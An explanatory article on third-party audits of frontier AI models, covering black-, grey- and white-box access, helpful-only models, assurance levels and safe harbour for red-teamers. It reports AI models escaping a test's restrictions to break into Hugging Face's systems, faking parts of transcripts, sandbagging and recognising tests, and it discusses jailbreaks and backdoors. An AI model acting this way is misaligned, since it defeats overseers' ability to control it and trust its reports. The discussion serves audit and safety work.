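# Third-party AI audits: the access auditors need and the legal protection of good-faith testing

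## What a third-party AI audit is

A third-party AI audit is an assessment of an AI model, or of the company that develops it, by people who do not work for that company. The idea comes from older trades, in which accountants check a firm's books, laboratories test electrical goods, and security firms break into a client's network, at the client's request, to find weaknesses. The auditor examines information that is not public and reports a conclusion that the public can use.

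*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that openness alone cannot settle whether the most capable AI systems are safe, because some of what companies know would help criminals or rivals if published. It also argues that outsiders have good reason to doubt a company's assessment of its own systems.

### How a model reaches the public

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. The developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of writing. At that stage it can continue almost any text, useful or vile. Developers then train it to be an assistant by giving it examples of good answers and using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. During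 training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and outside testers often work on one of these instead of the finished product.

Safety training happens at this later stage. It teaches the model to refuse some requests, such as one for help making a nerve agent. Much of the underlying knowledge stays in the model's weights, so a cleverly worded request can sometimes get an answer that a blunt one cannot. Developers can also train a helpful-only model, a version that answers every request, including harmful ones.

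Most large developers supplement the model's own refusals with safeguard classifiers, which are separate filters that scan what the user types and what the model writes and block anything that looks dangerous. In a finished product, the input filter, the model's refusal, or the output filter can therefore stop a harmful request. A tester who sees only an error message may not know which of them stopped it.

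Before releasing a model, the developer runs its own tests, usually in two stages. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes how the group's members do this. Staff first measure whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards, test whether those work, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can contribute at either stage.

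The public learns about these tests mainly from the system card (an older name is "model card"), a report that the developer publishes alongside a new model to describe its abilities, its risks and the tests used to assess them. Brundage and colleagues compare it to a company's financial statement, which management writes and somebody independent should check. Unlike financial statements, however, system cards have no settled format, and many mention outside testers only vaguely. Brundage and colleagues report that Google DeepMind often refers to outside testing without naming the testers, so readers cannot ask them what they did.

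### Four questions about one model

Suppose a company is about to release a model called Heron. The company states in the system card that Heron gives a beginner no serious help with biological weapons, because its safeguards stop such requests. An outsider could ask at least four questions about this claim, and people in the field often confuse them.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as how far Heron could take a beginner towards growing a dangerous virus. The evaluator assembles a set of tasks, runs the model on them and scores the results, perhaps comparing them with those of human experts. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is a real example. Running such a test is often easier than interpreting the score. Questions about pathogens may measure the ability to make a weapon or ordinary microbiology, and the Frontier Model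 Forum treats that doubt as one of the main things for an outside reviewer to examine. The score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the most the model can do, and too little effort can make a capable model look harmless.

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, in this case to see whether Heron can be made to hand over what it should refuse. The red-teamer might present the request as fiction or split it into innocent-looking pieces. One success proves that a hole exists, but repeated failures may only show that the attackers lacked skill or time. Brundage and colleagues make this point about penetration testing, the older practice of hiring people to break into computer networks, where a simulated attack can fail even though a government's hackers would succeed.

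An audit in the strict sense checks whether the company's statement about Heron is true. The auditor starts from a claim and looks for the evidence behind it. An auditor might rerun some of the company's tests, then check whether they measured the right thing and whether the results support the sentence in the system card. The auditor might also check whether the classifiers run on every version of the product or only on the one the company tested. Capability evaluations and red-teaming can both be part of an audit, but an audit can also consist almost entirely of reading. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI ran expensive experiments to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them with further training. Few outside groups have the equipment to repeat those experiments. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the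 company instead asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks, and changed the experiments in response to some of their recommendations.

*Does the company follow the rules that apply to Heron?* The outsider answers this with a compliance review, which compares what the company does with a law, contract or published policy. If a law requires a written safety framework, the reviewer checks that the framework exists and that staff follow it. The company could fail even if Heron were safe, or pass even if Heron's filters leaked badly, provided the rule required only paperwork.

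In the broad sense, all four count as third-party audits when outsiders carry them out. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing more narrowly, as rigorous checking of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They wrote that this kind of auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025. But their paper also counts one review from that period among the first audits at the lowest of its four proposed levels of assurance. In that review, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, examined Anthropic's report on sabotage risk.

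Official language does not help much either. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to pay for a yearly "independent audit of compliance" (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), but the work it describes is a compliance review. Companies use "assessor", "evaluator" and "auditor" for those who do this work, sometimes applying different terms to the same organisation. It is safer to classify the work by the question it was meant to answer than by the title of the resulting document.

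### Four kinds of access

What an auditor can find out depends on the auditor's affordances, meaning what the auditor can do or see. The usual scheme has four kinds of access and uses the terms "activations" and "gradients". Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. Gradients measure how the model's output would change if its weights or input changed slightly.

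| Access | What the auditor gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs, nothing more | Asking Heron 5,000 virology questions and scoring the answers |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information, such as word probabilities, some activations or the model's written reasoning | Reading Heron's reasoning for signs that it gave wrong answers on purpose |
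| White-box | Full access to weights, activations and gradients | Searching Heron's activations for a pattern that appears only during tests |
| Outside-the-box | Information about the model and the company: training data, code, logs, internal test results, staff | Comparing the figures in Heron's system card with the company's own test logs |

The second kind of access includes the first, and the third includes both. Outside-the-box access is separate, since an auditor can read a company's logs and interview its engineers without access to the model's weights.

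Two important affordances don't fit the scheme well: the use of a helpful-only model and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on chosen examples or rewards). Brundage and colleagues put both under outside-the-box access in their summary of the four kinds, but list them beside ordinary querying in a longer inventory. The second placement seems more natural, because a tester can query a helpful-only model just as a customer queries the public product. "Black-box access" is therefore an incomplete description. Two auditors could both have it, one to the public version of Heron with every filter running and the other to a version that refuses nothing, and honestly reach opposite conclusions about how dangerous the model is.

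At the start of 2026, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, often to the same product that any paying customer could use. Many people in the field think this access is too limited to support firm conclusions about safety.

### Invited auditors and uninvited researchers

Some outside testers are invited by the developer. They sign a contract, and the developer gives them what the two sides have agreed on, such as an unreleased checkpoint, a helpful-only model, or a set of internal documents. The terms can be restrictive. OpenAI, for example, requires its outside assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements, treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, and reviews and approves what assessors publish about their work. It also offers to pay all of them, but never on condition of a particular result.

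These auditors already have permission to attack the model. Their main constraints are limited access and too little time to use it. An auditor with two weeks and a slow connection to the wrong checkpoint can test legally but will learn very little.

Other auditors never get an invitation, or do not want one. An academic, a journalist or an independent security researcher opens an ordinary account and tests a product that is already on the market. Much of the value of this work is that nobody at the company chooses the topic or edits the findings. But the researcher's position is weak in a different way. Testing whether Heron's refusals hold up means trying to defeat them, which a product's terms of use may well forbid. To the company, the attempt looks much the same as a criminal's. The company can close the account, and in some circumstances it may have grounds to sue.

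Uninvited researchers mainly need protection. The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a promise or rule that protects good-faith research. Good-faith research means testing done to find and report flaws, within stated limits on harm, privacy and disclosure. Brundage and colleagues take the idea from computer security, where they consider legal safe harbours essential for constructive work on the riskier parts of a product. They would protect only researchers who follow established good practice, so that merely claiming to be a researcher would not be enough.

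The two groups' needs overlap somewhat. Invited auditors may also want legal protection, for instance in a dispute over what their contract allowed, and uninvited researchers often want better tools. An organisation can also belong to both groups if it has a contract with one developer and only a customer account with another. But most arguments about outside testing make more sense once it is clear which group they concern, since a promise not to sue does not give an invited auditor access to training logs, and on-site access for auditors does not help a graduate student who has just lost their account.

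### From GPT-4 to late 2026

Outside testing of unreleased models became a regular practice with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 after giving outside groups early versions to examine. One was the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. For GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and hacking, and some testers could read the model's reasoning. Government bodies in Britain and the United States also ran tests before release. But access usually stayed limited. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes outsiders often getting the final checkpoint shortly before public release.

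In 2026 the focus of audits moved from finished models to the companies that develop them. In March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Later, OpenAI models escaped the restrictions on an internal test and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved.

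In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. At the end of that month, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies had also signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

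The first results have been mixed. METR began work at Anthropic with employee-like access in October. It was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In November, OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as embedded assessors. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the access fell well short of the promise.

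Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the companies in the White House accord have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. They will have to do so without common standards. In September, Anthropic announced a joint effort with Accenture in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In the announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

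## How much auditors should see compared with the developer

The lack of a standard for embedded evaluators reflects an older disagreement about how much any outside auditor needs to see. Most arguments for deep access go back to Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. When they wrote, every publicly known outside audit of a leading proprietary model had relied on black-box access and little more than a model card. They worried that regulators would make this the norm.

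### The case against black-box audits

Their argument is that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they pick prompts that seem relevant and miss failures that only an unusual input would trigger. One such failure is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has planted through the training data and that a particular phrase triggers. An auditor who has asked Heron 5,000 questions about viruses knows only how it answered those questions. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can rule out a failure.

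A black-box tester also cannot test the system's components separately. If Heron's input filter stops every dangerous request, the tester cannot learn how the model would behave if someone got past the filter. The result also depends on the choice of questions, and a developer who knows the questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Prompting the model for explanations doesn't help much, because the explanations language models generate often differ from the process that produced their answers.

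White-box access gives auditors better ways to search for failures. With gradients, a computer can calculate attacks that a human would otherwise have to guess. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on a model whose weights anyone could download, then reusing them on the closed models. Auditors can also change a model's activations directly, which may expose failures that are hard to provoke with text.

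Looking inside a model can provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose auditors worry that Heron flatters its users' political views. They could train a small classifier on Heron's activations to tell whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, Heron probably isn't adjusting its answers to that claim. This is better evidence than any number of sample conversations, but only if the classifier would have found the signal had it been there. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect.

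Outside-the-box access helps in more ordinary ways. The developer's code and settings can save an auditor weeks of preparation. Internal test results show what the company has already tested, so the auditor can test other things. With the training data, the auditor can check whether it included the test questions, in which case a high score means little. Records show what managers did when a result was bad.

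The paper's two formal conclusions are milder than its title: readers cannot interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had, and white-box and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny than black-box access alone. But Casper and colleagues also call the deeper kinds of access "necessary but not sufficient for rigor", and warn that a weak audit can do harm by giving the public false confidence. Whether deeper access is necessary depends on the claim being audited. A finite number of queries cannot prove the company's claim that Heron *never* helps with weapons, but an auditor can use sampling to check a claim that Heron refuses 98% of such requests from a defined set.

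### What later work added

In 2024 the main worry was that testers would ask the wrong questions. It has since become clear that a model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that outside evaluators need white-box access to deal with this, because a model may suspect a test without its reasoning trace showing it. One remedy is steering, which means changing the model's activations while it runs.

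Sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on a test, raises a similar problem. When METR evaluated OpenAI's o3 model, it warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it lacked information needed to interpret the results. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, cites that warning to argue that regulators need access to model weights.

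*Audit Cards* (2025) also addresses disclosure. It offers a template in which evaluators report six kinds of information about how they did the work, justify their choices, and state their assumptions and limitations.

### Parity and least access

Casper and colleagues make a case for more access without fixing an amount. One way to fix it is the parity principle: **an auditor checking a claim should have at least the access on which the developer based that claim.** If the company concluded that Heron is harmless by testing a helpful-only version, the auditor gets the helpful-only version. If it relied on a search through internal logs, the auditor gets to search the logs. Without this, part of the evidence stays out of the auditor's reach, and the auditor has to take the company's word for it. (Some people use "access parity" for a broader demand, that outside researchers should have a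 company's best internal models for their own work. That is a separate proposal.)

The rival rule is that auditors should get only the access they need to answer the question. It comes from computer security, where each extra permission gives an intruder more to steal and a careless user more to leak. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) bases its proposed controls on such principles, including need-to-know, time limits and sharing as little data as possible. The report, which Google supported, also calls for enough access to make outside evaluation meaningful.

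AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, takes a similar position. It calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" and doesn't compare that access with the developer's. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, applies it by testing unreleased models in a form as close as possible to the one customers will get. That form suits a claim about the product, but it would be the wrong version to test for a claim about what Heron could do without its safeguards.

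Each rule has a weakness. Under parity, a developer that has barely examined its own system only has to give the auditor similarly limited access. Under least access, someone must decide in advance how much access is sufficient, and in practice the developer often makes that decision.

### Three hard cases

**A claim about outputs only.** Suppose the company says Heron gives male and female job applicants the same average score. Both rules lead to black-box access, and the auditor would do better to negotiate for more queries than for access to the activations. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that internal access barely improved simulated auditors' estimates of such a gap between groups.

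This assumes that the outputs are genuine. Goyal and colleagues also simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance at spotting this, however many queries they made. The models were tiny, with five numbers as input, but the problem seems general because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which input produced it. An auditor with grounds to distrust the company therefore needs more than outputs, even to check a claim about outputs.

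The Hugging Face investigation is the best real example of a claim that rests on internal logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI set the dates in scope and that the investigators had seven agreed questions. The original plan was two days on the premises, but the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put the datasets together and came back for two more days. They then reported that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them a third time and supplied a fuller set. Nobody had known at the start which logs the investigators would need at a minimum.

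Parity with the developer is the better rule here, because the auditor would start with the same logs that the company's own staff were searching. But the logs alone would not have been enough. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also found that the models under investigation had faked parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts. An auditor with the developer's logs but a fraction of its time does not really have parity. The investigation also did not test OpenAI's own account of the incident, which was out of scope and which METR did not see before publication.

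Suppose the company tested an early version of Heron, published a claim about it and then deleted the model. Parity requires giving the auditor the access on which the developer based the claim, and its staff could query the model at the time. The principle is therefore not satisfied just because neither the staff nor the auditor can run the model now. The company should keep a copy for as long as it relies on the claim. If it hasn't, the auditor should report that it checked only the records of the tests.

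Under the least-access rule, how much an auditor should see depends on the question the auditor is trying to answer. Transcripts may be enough to establish what the model did last July, but finding out whether it would do the same again requires running it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that the Hugging Face investigators could not query as an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. If OpenAI's staff drew any conclusions from running that model, parity would have entitled the investigators to run it too. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors penalise unjustified refusals by drawing an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as a sign that the missing evidence is unfavourable.

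The parity and least-access rules conflict much less if they govern different things. Parity can determine what evidence an auditor may examine, and least access can determine which people see it, for how long, and whether they may take copies. Neither rule covers how hard an auditor should look for dangers that the company has made no claim about. The usual approach to that question is to give more access when the risk is greater, which requires a way to describe different levels of access.

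### The access levels

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access for auditors in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Earlier schemes dealt mainly with access to the model. This one also covers information and time, on the grounds that an auditor can lack model access, information or time. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

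| Level | Model access | Information | Time | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to the unreleased model, its checkpoints and a helpful-only version; reasoning traces; switching safeguard classifiers on and off | The model's standing instructions; topics included in and excluded from training data; brief statements about internal tests; how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 working days | Whether the model has obvious dangers or weaknesses |
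| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data; word probabilities; control over how the model picks words; classifier responses | Tool and run-time settings; a detailed description of the company's test methods | At least 20 working days | What the model can do under targeted elicitation, and how its safeguards hold up under pressure |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any objective; the classifiers themselves | A breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; staff access rules | More than 20 working days | The most accurate estimate of the model's limits, and whether the company's reported results are sound |

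The authors match the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is also the source of the 20 days. In practice, access has often fallen short of that. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had about a week. The paper is slightly inconsistent about AL1. Its text describes an auditor with too little time to design new tests or repeat old ones, but its table grants the full 20 days.

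Auditors at AL1 can receive very little information. In one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The assurance is useful, but the auditor has to trust the company it is auditing. At AL3, the auditor could read the internal results.

Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another. For example, a black-box tester may miss a backdoor even with the entire training dataset. They accept that some access can partly make up for limited time, since a tester who sees word probabilities needs fewer repeated samples. They think developers can already provide AL2 access. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

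Fine-tuning does not fit neatly into the four kinds of access, and these schemes also classify it differently. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box.

### The assurance levels

An access level describes what an auditor receives, whereas the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence a reader can place in the auditor's conclusion. The AALs cover the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues want to prevent what they call abstraction errors, in which a finding is correct about the thing examined but misleading about the whole. For example, an auditor might clear the public version of Heron while staff use an internal version with no filters and far wider permissions.

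At **AAL-1 (limited assurance)**, a small team spends a few weeks to a few months examining one system, mostly by querying it. The team might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that Heron can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It can't tell whether more skilful elicitation would have found something, or whether staff follow the procedures they showed the team. This level can fall short of parity because the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without verifying them.

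An AAL-2 audit provides moderate assurance. Over several months, auditors with grey-box access read internal documents, interview staff and rerun a sample of the company's own tests. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers get. They could then report that the company's results are reproducible and that staff followed the release rules for Heron. The audit should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but it would probably miss a determined fraud, because the auditors assume that the parts they didn't sample resemble the parts they did.

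At AAL-3, the high-assurance level, auditors have white-box access to every model for years, monitor the company continuously and may investigate anything. They could conclude that the company has done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. They would catch most attempts at concealment, but not one that corrupted the monitoring equipment.

At **AAL-4, very high assurance**, auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat and has ample resources to do it. Several independent teams use tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections, and could confirm that a company is keeping to an agreement even if it tried to evade the checks. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

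They estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, but called these figures very uncertain. In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 was immediately achievable. They recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible during 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

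### What developers object to

Developers have some reason to worry about trade secrets. Word probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and design, and an auditor who works for several companies may carry know-how between them. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and reply that auditors can run their analyses on the developer's servers without copying the weights. They add that employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers. That is a fair answer to the concern about know-how, but hackers could also break into auditors' own computers.

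Security is the more serious objection, because the theft of a model or a list of tricks that defeat its safeguards would harm the public as well as the developer. Hurel and colleagues identify seven kinds of risk, including stolen passwords and access that continues after the audit ends. Advocates of deep access answer that secure rooms, remote analysis and contracts can reduce the danger to a tolerable level. This is plausible, but so far it is mostly a judgement based on other industries.

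Audits also require someone at the company to supervise the auditors and answer their questions, possibly while a release waits. Computing is expensive too. METR estimates that the Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of model access, which OpenAI provided free. An outside review of the company's own experiments, such as the one OpenAI arranged for gpt-oss, avoids most of the computing bill. It is a good substitute when the question is whether the company ran its experiment properly, but it is less reassuring if the company may have chosen which outputs to show.

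Some auditors may be unable to use deep access. The Frontier Model Forum says that the depth of an assessment should depend partly on the assessor's qualifications. A team with one week will get little from a thousand pages of documents, and Goyal and colleagues found that extra internal access sometimes made their simulated lie detectors worse at recognising unfamiliar kinds of lie. But Casper and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot develop methods for models they never get to study. Refusing access because auditors lack skill therefore helps to keep them inexperienced. Developers can help auditors learn faster by supplying working code and technical support, and a lead auditor who lacks a skill can hire a subcontractor who has it.

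## Testing models with their safeguards removed

Even the lowest access level that Charnock and colleagues propose includes a helpful-only version of the model. Auditors want it because the public model's refusals can hide its capabilities.

### Versions that are easy to confuse

Developers train a helpful-only model to be an assistant, so it should follow instructions and use tools about as well as the public model does. People often confuse helpful-only models with four other things.

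A base model, saved before assistant training, is poor at answering questions. If an auditor types a question about growing a virus, it may write three more questions, as if writing an exam paper. A low score on a test of such questions would therefore reveal little about what the model knows.

A deployed model with its safeguard classifiers off still has the refusals it learned in training. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. Fable, the public form, has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic relaxes some of them in Mythos for vetted customers. Anthropic writes at one point that Mythos "has no safeguards", but it also reports that Mythos refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Mythos is therefore not helpful-only, and Anthropic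 lists the helpful-only version separately.

The vaguest description is "fewer mitigations," which OpenAI uses for some of the models it gave to outside testers of GPT-5. The phrase could cover anything from one disabled filter to the removal of all refusal training, so an auditor who reports a result from such a model should list the safeguards that were still in place.

A tester can also use a jailbreak, a trick that gets the public model to comply. A jailbreak may work on one question and fail on the next, and it may make the answers worse. When outside testers send OpenAI a jailbreak that gets past its policies, the company also measures how much ability the model loses under it. A jailbroken model's score is best read as a minimum, because a better jailbreak might have brought out more ability.

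### What a model can do and what it will do

In an invented example, an auditor puts 200 hazardous questions to the public version of a model called Heron. It refuses 190 and answers 8 of the other 10 correctly. The helpful-only version answers 150 of the same 200 correctly.

| How the auditor scores the test | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public version, refusals count as wrong | 8 ÷ 200 | 4% |
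| Public version, refused questions left out | 8 ÷ 10 | 80% |
| Public version, refusals count as right | (190 + 8) ÷ 200 | 99% |
| Helpful-only version | 150 ÷ 200 | 75% |

The 4% score combines how often Heron answered with how often its answers were correct. Heron answered 5% of the questions and got 80% of those right (0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04). The company could halve the score by training Heron to refuse more often, without reducing its knowledge.

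A model's test results can differ widely depending on which safeguards are in place. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for tasks that involve writing a working demonstration of a software flaw. Astra completed 2.4% of them under its standard safeguards and 92% under the looser ones that OpenAI offers to verified security staff. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% and 90%, respectively. Someone who saw only the results under standard safeguards would conclude that Astra was less capable than Sol at these tasks.

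The middle rows of the table show two ways to correct for refusals without a helpful-only model. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which gives the highest score the model could have reached. This is enough if even that score is below the danger threshold. On a test of fixing errors in laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41%, or 45% after the correction, against a threshold of 54%. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, it scored 63%, or 90% after the correction, against a threshold of 80%. Because the second test's two scores fall on either side of the threshold, only a version of Astra that answers the questions properly can show whether the model exceeds it. OpenAI cautiously treated the result as above the threshold.

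SecureBio corrects for refusals by leaving refused questions out of the score. This works if the remaining questions are typical of the whole set, but a model may well refuse the most dangerous questions and answer the easier ones. In the Heron example, the corrected score is 80%, based on only ten answers, while the true figure is 75%.

### Why the safeguarded version needs testing too

The 75% is an estimate of what someone could get from Heron after defeating every safeguard. It also suggests what a thief could get, since someone who stole the weights would run the model without the filters and could remove the refusals by fine-tuning. But the company claimed in the system card that its safeguards stop dangerous requests, and testing a version without them cannot check that claim.

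SecureBio therefore tested Astra in both states. With safeguards in place, the model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. The second figure matters because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first.

Switching the safeguards off one at a time also helps, because it shows how much protection each one provides. If Heron refuses only 20 of the 200 questions with its classifiers off, nearly all the protection comes from the classifiers, and anyone who gets around them will get most of what the helpful-only version would provide. If Heron still refuses 180, an attacker has two defences to beat. The original test, with everything running, would have given 4% in either case.

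Testing two versions can also support two separate safety arguments. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign on its own. The helpful-only version fell well short of the necessary ability, and the fully trained model refused. Either finding alone would have been reassuring. When Anthropic later ran its influence test on the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, the score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for the model and used simulated people as targets. Until a better test exists, the company cannot argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability, so refusals and other safeguards matter more.

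### Who has used these versions

OpenAI has given the clearest account of outsiders using helpful-only models. It invited a panel of biology experts to try them before it released ChatGPT Agent (a product that carries out tasks on a computer) and GPT-5. The experts made up their own scenarios and worked through them from start to finish. They scored how useful the model's guidance would be to an expert like themselves and to a novice, and noted where it gave step-by-step help and where it gave only a summary. OpenAI used the results in its decisions to release both products.

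This kind of probing can find dangers that a fixed list of questions would miss. But the scores are experts' opinions about what a novice could do, and an expert may fill a gap in the instructions without noticing that a beginner would be stuck there.

Organisations that tested GPT-5 for biological and hacking risks received versions with and without safety mitigations. By default, OpenAI gives outsiders the version it intends to release, but it provides helpful-only models "when the evaluations necessitate it".

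For Astra, which came out in September 2026, OpenAI describes the following access:

| Tester | What it tested | Version of Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biological ability and refusals | A pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two safeguarded configurations |
| Irregular, a security company | Hacking ability | Not specified |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | A near-final version, with visible reasoning for two of the three days |
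| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body | Whether the model stays within its task | Not specified, but with visible reasoning |
| Four private red-teaming companies | Whether the safeguards can be defeated | The safeguarded system, with feedback on which stage blocked a request |

The version of Astra that Irregular tested probably had weakened safeguards, because it solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, and the standard version would presumably have refused much of that work. The red-teaming companies were attacking the safeguards themselves, so they didn't need a helpful-only model.

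An auditor with access to a helpful-only model may still publish figures from another version. SecureBio ran its virology questions on the ordinary pre-release checkpoint with the filters off and excluded refusals. It used the helpful-only version for other tasks, including one on evading the screening meant to catch orders for dangerous DNA. On that task, the model gave the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full marks, though SecureBio's reviewers doubted that the plan would work reliably.

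Anthropic states that its outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. In October, Anthropic reported that AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards on Claude Mythos 5 for a test in July, in which the model acted against real people outside the test. AISI had published results for an earlier model in April, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. That model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, but AISI did not state which version it had used or whether any safeguards were on. The high score makes it unlikely that the model refused many tasks, but a version without harmlessness training might have scored higher.

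AISI did not get every later model. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model in September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had done so. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get new models from either company. According to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), the US government had asked developers not to share models with AISI before release but has since dropped the request.

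It is hard to say how common helpful-only access is across the industry because, as Brundage and colleagues note, developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts whose terms rarely become public. Uninvited researchers generally don't get helpful-only versions of closed models. They can try to bypass the public product's safeguards, or study models whose weights anyone can download.

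### Objections

One objection is that the helpful-only version may be better or worse at the task than the released model, because the two were trained differently. OpenAI has published some direct comparisons for Astra. The helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40 at predicting how mutations would affect a human protein. The helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary one 0.42 at predicting which bat coronaviruses could enter which mammals' cells. OpenAI's provisional danger thresholds were 0.60 and 0.75, so neither difference affected the conclusion, but a gap of that size could matter for a model closer to a threshold.

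An auditor can reduce this uncertainty by giving both versions harmless questions of similar difficulty. If the two versions do equally well on these, a large gap on the hazardous questions probably comes from refusals. The auditor should also count how often the helpful-only version refuses, because training to remove refusals doesn't always remove all of them. For a safety decision, it is sensible to use the higher of the two scores, as OpenAI did on the protein test.

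The danger of theft or misuse is harder to dismiss. Anthropic judged in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack. Outside access adds people and accounts, but developers already make these models for their own tests, so keeping auditors out would not remove the danger of a break-in at the company. If auditors send their questions to the developer's servers, somebody who steals a password can misuse the model until the company notices, but does not get a copy of the weights. The danger is a good reason to limit who can use a helpful-only model and to monitor their use, but a weaker reason to withhold it from every auditor, particularly when the company has based its own safety claim on tests of that version.

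The last objection is correct. A helpful-only model's answers show what it can do when someone asks for harm, but they are weak evidence of whether the released model would cause harm that nobody had requested. Removing the refusals may also change other parts of the model's behaviour, so an auditor cannot assume the two versions have the same inclinations.

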